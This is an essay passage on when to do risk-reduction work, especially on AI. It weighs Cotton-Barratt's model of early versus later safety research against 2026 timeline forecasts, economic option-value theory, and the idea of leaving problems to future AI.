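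### Cotton-Barratt on risks that come early

Another commenter pointed out that AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and that most safety research might happen after year 20. Someone working now would then contribute a much larger share of the research available if AI arrives in 10 years than if it arrives in 50. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) builds a model around this point, since only people working now can prepare for a danger that comes soon, while many others will have a chance to prepare for one that comes late.

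The model assumes that extra work has diminishing returns. Suppose a problem might take anywhere from one to 10,000 years of a researcher's time to solve, and the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that range. Each tenfold increase in total work then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. One extra year of work adds about one percentage point if other people will do ten years' worth, but only about a tenth of a point if they will do a hundred. The value of extra work is roughly inversely proportional to the total that people will do before the deadline.

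Cotton-Barratt uses this to compare safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with safety work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now:

value of work on early AI / value of work on later AI = P × N × R

He also considers a case in which work on each problem attracts more work, so that adding 1% to the total now keeps it 1% higher at every later date. The time left then doesn't matter, but the amount of existing work does, because a year of research is a larger percentage increase in a small field. In this growth model, the ratio is P × H.

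Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Cotton-Barratt worked, supplied estimates of the four inputs:

| Input | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| P: chance of early AI ÷ chance of later AI | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| N: relevance of today's work to early AI ÷ relevance to later AI | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| R: total work on later AI ÷ total work on early AI, by the time each arrives | 10 | 1.4–30 |
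| H: past work on later AI ÷ past work on early AI | 3 | 1–10 |

With the medians, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on early AI is worth about three times as much as extra work on later AI. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on later AI is worth about one and a half times as much as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. He is most confident that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude.

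Even that depends on mid-range estimates. In the direct-work model, setting every input to its lowest value gives 0.12, and setting every input to its highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt warns that the assumption about diminishing returns also matters. If the value of extra work fell only with the square root of the total, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2 and the answer would be close to 1.

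He had another reason to suspect that people neglect early risks. If a danger has a 1% chance of arriving soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for that case will probably seem to have wasted their time. People dislike looking foolish, so too few may take on this work.

### What the forecasts of 2026 change

Cotton-Barratt's inputs are dated, because they reflect what between five and eight people thought in 2015, and more than half of the period he called "soon" has passed.

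The clearest change to P comes from newer AI forecasts. In 2026 Ord gave an even chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2038. He meant AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that was doubling the speed of scientific progress. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within three years and a 10% chance that it would take more than a century. If "soon" means the 20 years from 2026, he puts the chance of arrival in that period above 50% and the chance of arrival in the following 50 years below 40%, so P is more than 1.25.

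Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects it sooner. His forecast implies a 28% chance that AI matching top human experts at nearly all mental work will arrive during the current American presidential term, a 35% chance during the next and a 13% chance during the one after. That leaves 24% for everything later, so P is more than 3.

| Forecast | P | Direct-work model | Growth model |
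|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford median, 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Ord, 2026, "soon" = 20 years | over 1.2 | over 18 | over 3.7 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026, "soon" = 20 years | over 3 | over 47 | over 9 |
| Ord, 2026, "soon" = 5 years | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.75 |

With a 20-year boundary, both models now favour work on early AI. But twenty years is a long time for someone planning a project in 2026. Ord gives AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in the next five years. Moving the boundary to five years brings P back almost to its 2015 value, and the models give different results again. Whether they agree therefore depends on the cut-off, which Cotton-Barratt said was somewhat arbitrary.

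The table keeps the old values of N, R and H, which have probably changed too. Many safety researchers now test existing language models, which is mainly work on early AI. If three times as much work had now been done on early AI as on later AI, H would be a third instead of 3. With the five-year boundary, the growth model would then give 0.08, which strongly favours later AI. An R of 10 still looks reasonable for some comparisons, because the total work done in a field that grows by 15% a year increases tenfold in about 16 years.

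Shorter forecasts also weaken Ord's original case for growth. His median forecast of 2038 is close to the 2040 in the survey he cited in 2014, but 2038 is only 12 years away, while 2040 was then 26 years away. At 20% growth a year, an hour spent early on recruitment yields about nine hours over 12 years, compared with about a hundred over 25. Nearsightedness is also a smaller problem, because researchers can now study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones.

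Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI transforms the world first, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. On Kokotajlo's figures, a project that took effect in January 2033 would keep only 37%. To match a project that took effect immediately, Ord's book would need to be 1.25 times as valuable before accounting for this risk, and the 2033 project 2.7 times as valuable. Good opportunities often differ in value by more than these multiples.

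Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds a factor that Cotton-Barratt's model leaves out, the value of the future if AI doesn't take over. Two researchers estimated this value for scenarios in which AI automates its own research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. They worried that a sudden arrival in 2027 would make it easier for a small group to seize power, and that authoritarian governments would have more influence by 2045. One estimated that the 2035 future would be 29% more valuable than the 2027 one, and the other estimated 54%. By these estimates, cutting the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

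Forethought concludes that people who can already do direct work against AI takeover should probably focus on scenarios where AI comes soonest, because newcomers could not be trained in time. Funders have more influence if AI comes around 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People trying to improve what happens after a successful transition may do best to plan for 2045. These recommendations are based on how much difference the work would make in each scenario, so each person still has to account for how likely the scenarios are.

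The recommendations rest on weak estimates. For the 2027 case, one researcher gave a 57% chance that people with good enough values would end up with power, and the other gave 16%. They admit that they could have reversed the ranking if they had made the estimates on a different day. The division of labour is more persuasive, because it depends mainly on how long it takes to train people and spend money.

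Ord reached a similar view in a 2026 interview with Wiblin. He agreed that work that prepares for an early arrival has special advantages, such as being more neglected, and thought governments still paid too little attention to the possibility. But he rejected the advice that everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two, preferring that different people specialise in different time horizons.

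### Was Ord's advice right?

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett reposted Ord's 2014 essay on the EA Forum and asked whether the community had divided its resources well in the decade since. Readers voted in a poll on whether it should have invested more in community growth and less in research. One respondent thought the community still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and that other projects had repeatedly taken resources from things that were growing well. But they hesitated to be too confident because the existing approach had been very successful. Another suggested working with the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose more useful careers. A third respondent said their answer was largely based on their belief that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion.

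Three comments from people who chose to reply can't settle the question. Nobody can observe how the decade would have gone if the community had recruited more people and done less research, and members of a community may overrate its growth.

The history of AI gives better evidence on nearsightedness. Researchers didn't introduce the transformer, the design behind today's language models, until 2017, so anyone who worked on the safety of a particular kind of AI in 2014 had to guess at the design, and many guessed wrong. But some early research carried over to later systems. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked better, and companies later used much the same method to train chatbots. The team could do this work without waiting for a dangerous system, though they needed a working one to experiment on.

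Early growth has some clear successes too. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined. About ten years ago Ord had to ask what "AI governance" meant, and the field now has hundreds of specialists. Nobody knows how much of this growth would have happened anyway once AI became famous, so these cases support the direction of Ord's advice much more strongly than his factor of ten.

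### Waiting for better information

Economists have studied a more general version of the choice between acting now and waiting to learn more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when development is irreversible and nobody yet knows how much people will value the wilderness.

Suppose developing a piece of land is worth 60, while preserving it will turn out to be worth either 20 or 90, with equal probability. Preservation is worth 55 on average, so someone who had to make a final decision now would develop the land. Someone who could wait until the true value became known would develop in the bad case, for 60, and preserve in the good case, for 90, which averages 75. The 15 points gained by waiting are called the quasi-option value, and waiting is worthwhile if the delay loses less than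 that. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

The argument can also favour early action. If people cut pollution now, they can resume it if they learn that the damage would have been trivial, but if they wait and an ecosystem collapses, they learn too late to save it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that the costs of prevention can be irreversible too. A country that buys specialised equipment to prevent a danger may have no other use for it.

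The following calculation combines the two effects. A safety programme costs C, and there is a chance p that the danger is real, in which case the programme prevents a loss of B. Waiting would reveal whether the danger is real, but there is a chance k that the programme would then come too late. Acting now is worth p × B − C, and waiting is worth (1 − k) × p × (B − C). If the programme is worth its cost today, acting now is better when:

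k > (1 − p) × C / [p × (B − C)]

The table shows how large k has to be if the programme costs 6.

| Chance that the danger is real | Loss prevented: 20 | Loss prevented: 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 0.6% |
| 10% | better to wait in any case | 5.4% |
| 1% | better to wait in any case | 60% |

Learning more before acting can save at most C, the loss from running an unnecessary programme, but missing the deadline loses everything the programme would have protected. So when the stakes are very high and the danger is fairly likely to be real, even a small chance of being too late justifies acting now. When the danger is improbable, waiting can be right even if the stakes are high. These conclusions also depend on the programme being safe. If it could cause a catastrophe itself, as permanent global surveillance might, C would be enormous and learning first would be worth much more.

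The value of waiting also depends on how fast people learn. *Technical Uncertainty in Real Options with Learning* (2018) models a company deciding whether to exploit a reserve, such as an oil field, without knowing how much it holds. If the estimate is low and the right to invest lasts a long time, waiting is worth more to a company that learns quickly. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) draws a similar lesson for climate policy, where waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping favour early action. It reports that early action is usually better under realistic assumptions, because emissions are so hard to reverse.

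In Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives whatever people decide, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". But often people learn only by trying something. For example, finding out how fast a factory can grow food without sunlight requires building one. In such cases, the value of information is a reason to start a small trial early. The commenter on Ord's essay made a similar point about concrete research.

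Whether expecting to learn more is a reason for caution depends on the details of each case. Economists use the term "precautionary effect" for the idea that people who expect to learn more should be more careful in the meantime. *Preferences Yielding the “Precautionary Effect”* (2009) finds that this holds for every kind of information only under restrictive assumptions about what people value. Someone who expects better information may reasonably take more risk today, for example if they'll be able to correct a mistake once they learn of it.

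### Leaving problems to later AI

Another reason to wait is that better tools may make the work easy. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider the most extreme form of this argument. On this view, superintelligent AI will take over if its goals conflict with ours, and no other preparation will matter. If its goals are good, it can solve the remaining problems better than people could. People should therefore work only on giving AI the right goals.

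The argument for waiting is right about some problems. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, searching for drugs without it today helps only the patients who fall ill before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also mostly leave nanotechnology until later, although they want a few people to learn about it in case it affects other problems.

But some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize a government. A more capable system could not easily restore the balance of power afterwards, since the same group would control it. AI might also spread effective propaganda before anyone can use it to help people reason better. In other cases, people could postpone the problem until AI can help. For example, countries could agree not to send probes beyond the solar system until they have decided how to share what the probes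 might claim.

For some other problems, the opportunity to act comes well before the problem itself. Governments are now setting rules for autonomous weapons that may shape how many they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last comparably important one has barely changed in nearly 60 years. Some delays would persist even with superintelligent advice, because treaties take years to negotiate, officials need time to learn, and elected leaders serve fixed terms.

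One opportunity for a deal lasts only until someone wins the race to superintelligence. Suppose America and China each think they might lose. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, because the first 20% would already make a country extremely rich. They could both gain by promising in advance to share. Once one has won, it no longer has that reason to agree. However, the promise would have to bind the winner, and nobody has shown how to ensure that.

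Forethought, which published the paper, also recommends work that makes useful help available sooner, such as testing AI tools for negotiation and removing rules that keep governments from using advanced AI. Getting this help even a few months earlier could matter if a problem and its solution arrive close together.

When Moorhouse and MacAskill announced the paper on the EA Forum, Greg Colbourn objected that it assumes people can control superintelligent AI. He put the risk of takeover at about 90% and thought the only real remedy was not to build such AI. Moorhouse replied that this disagreement affects the value of other work less than it seems to. Preparations for a world without takeover matter only if takeover doesn't happen, so someone who puts its probability at 60% should value them about 0.4 times as highly (40/99) as someone who puts it at 1%. At 90%, the figure would be about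 0.1.

The reply assumes that people would be equally good at both kinds of work. If stopping development were the only way to survive, as Colbourn believes, work that assumed superintelligence would be built would be worth very little. But a treaty against building it would also have a long lead time, so this is no reason to leave treaties to later AI.

### Matching the work to the risk

A risk is fast if it may arrive before a long project could finish, and slow if it leaves decades to prepare. Many risks could be either, so a group can assign some people to prepare for early arrival and others for late arrival, with each person specialising in one. Improving factors shared by many risks is particularly useful when timing is uncertain, because the improvements can help whichever danger comes first.

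| Kind of work | Fast risk | Slow risk | Uncertain timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work on a specific remedy | Start now, with remedies that could be ready soon | Wait for a clearer view of the danger, unless the lead time is long | Have some people start now, in case the risk comes early |
| Course setting | Do it quickly, alongside direct work | Start early and repeat as evidence arrives | Study first the questions whose answers would change the plan |
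| Training, recruitment and investment | Only what will pay off in time | Start early, while growth is still easy | Continue, but don't rely on decades of growth |
| Research in several dependent stages | Look for a shorter route | Count back from the deadline and start the first stage in time | Start the first stage if it is cheap |
| Treaties and institutions | Use existing ones and agree on emergency measures | Negotiate before rivals know who would gain | Start now, with terms that people can revise |
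| Costly measures that are hard to undo | Act if the danger is credible and the measure is safer than waiting | Wait while information is arriving quickly | Begin with small trials that people can reverse |
| Problems that later technology may solve | Prepare for those that will arrive before the technology | Leave most of them, but keep a few experts | Protect opportunities that might close early |
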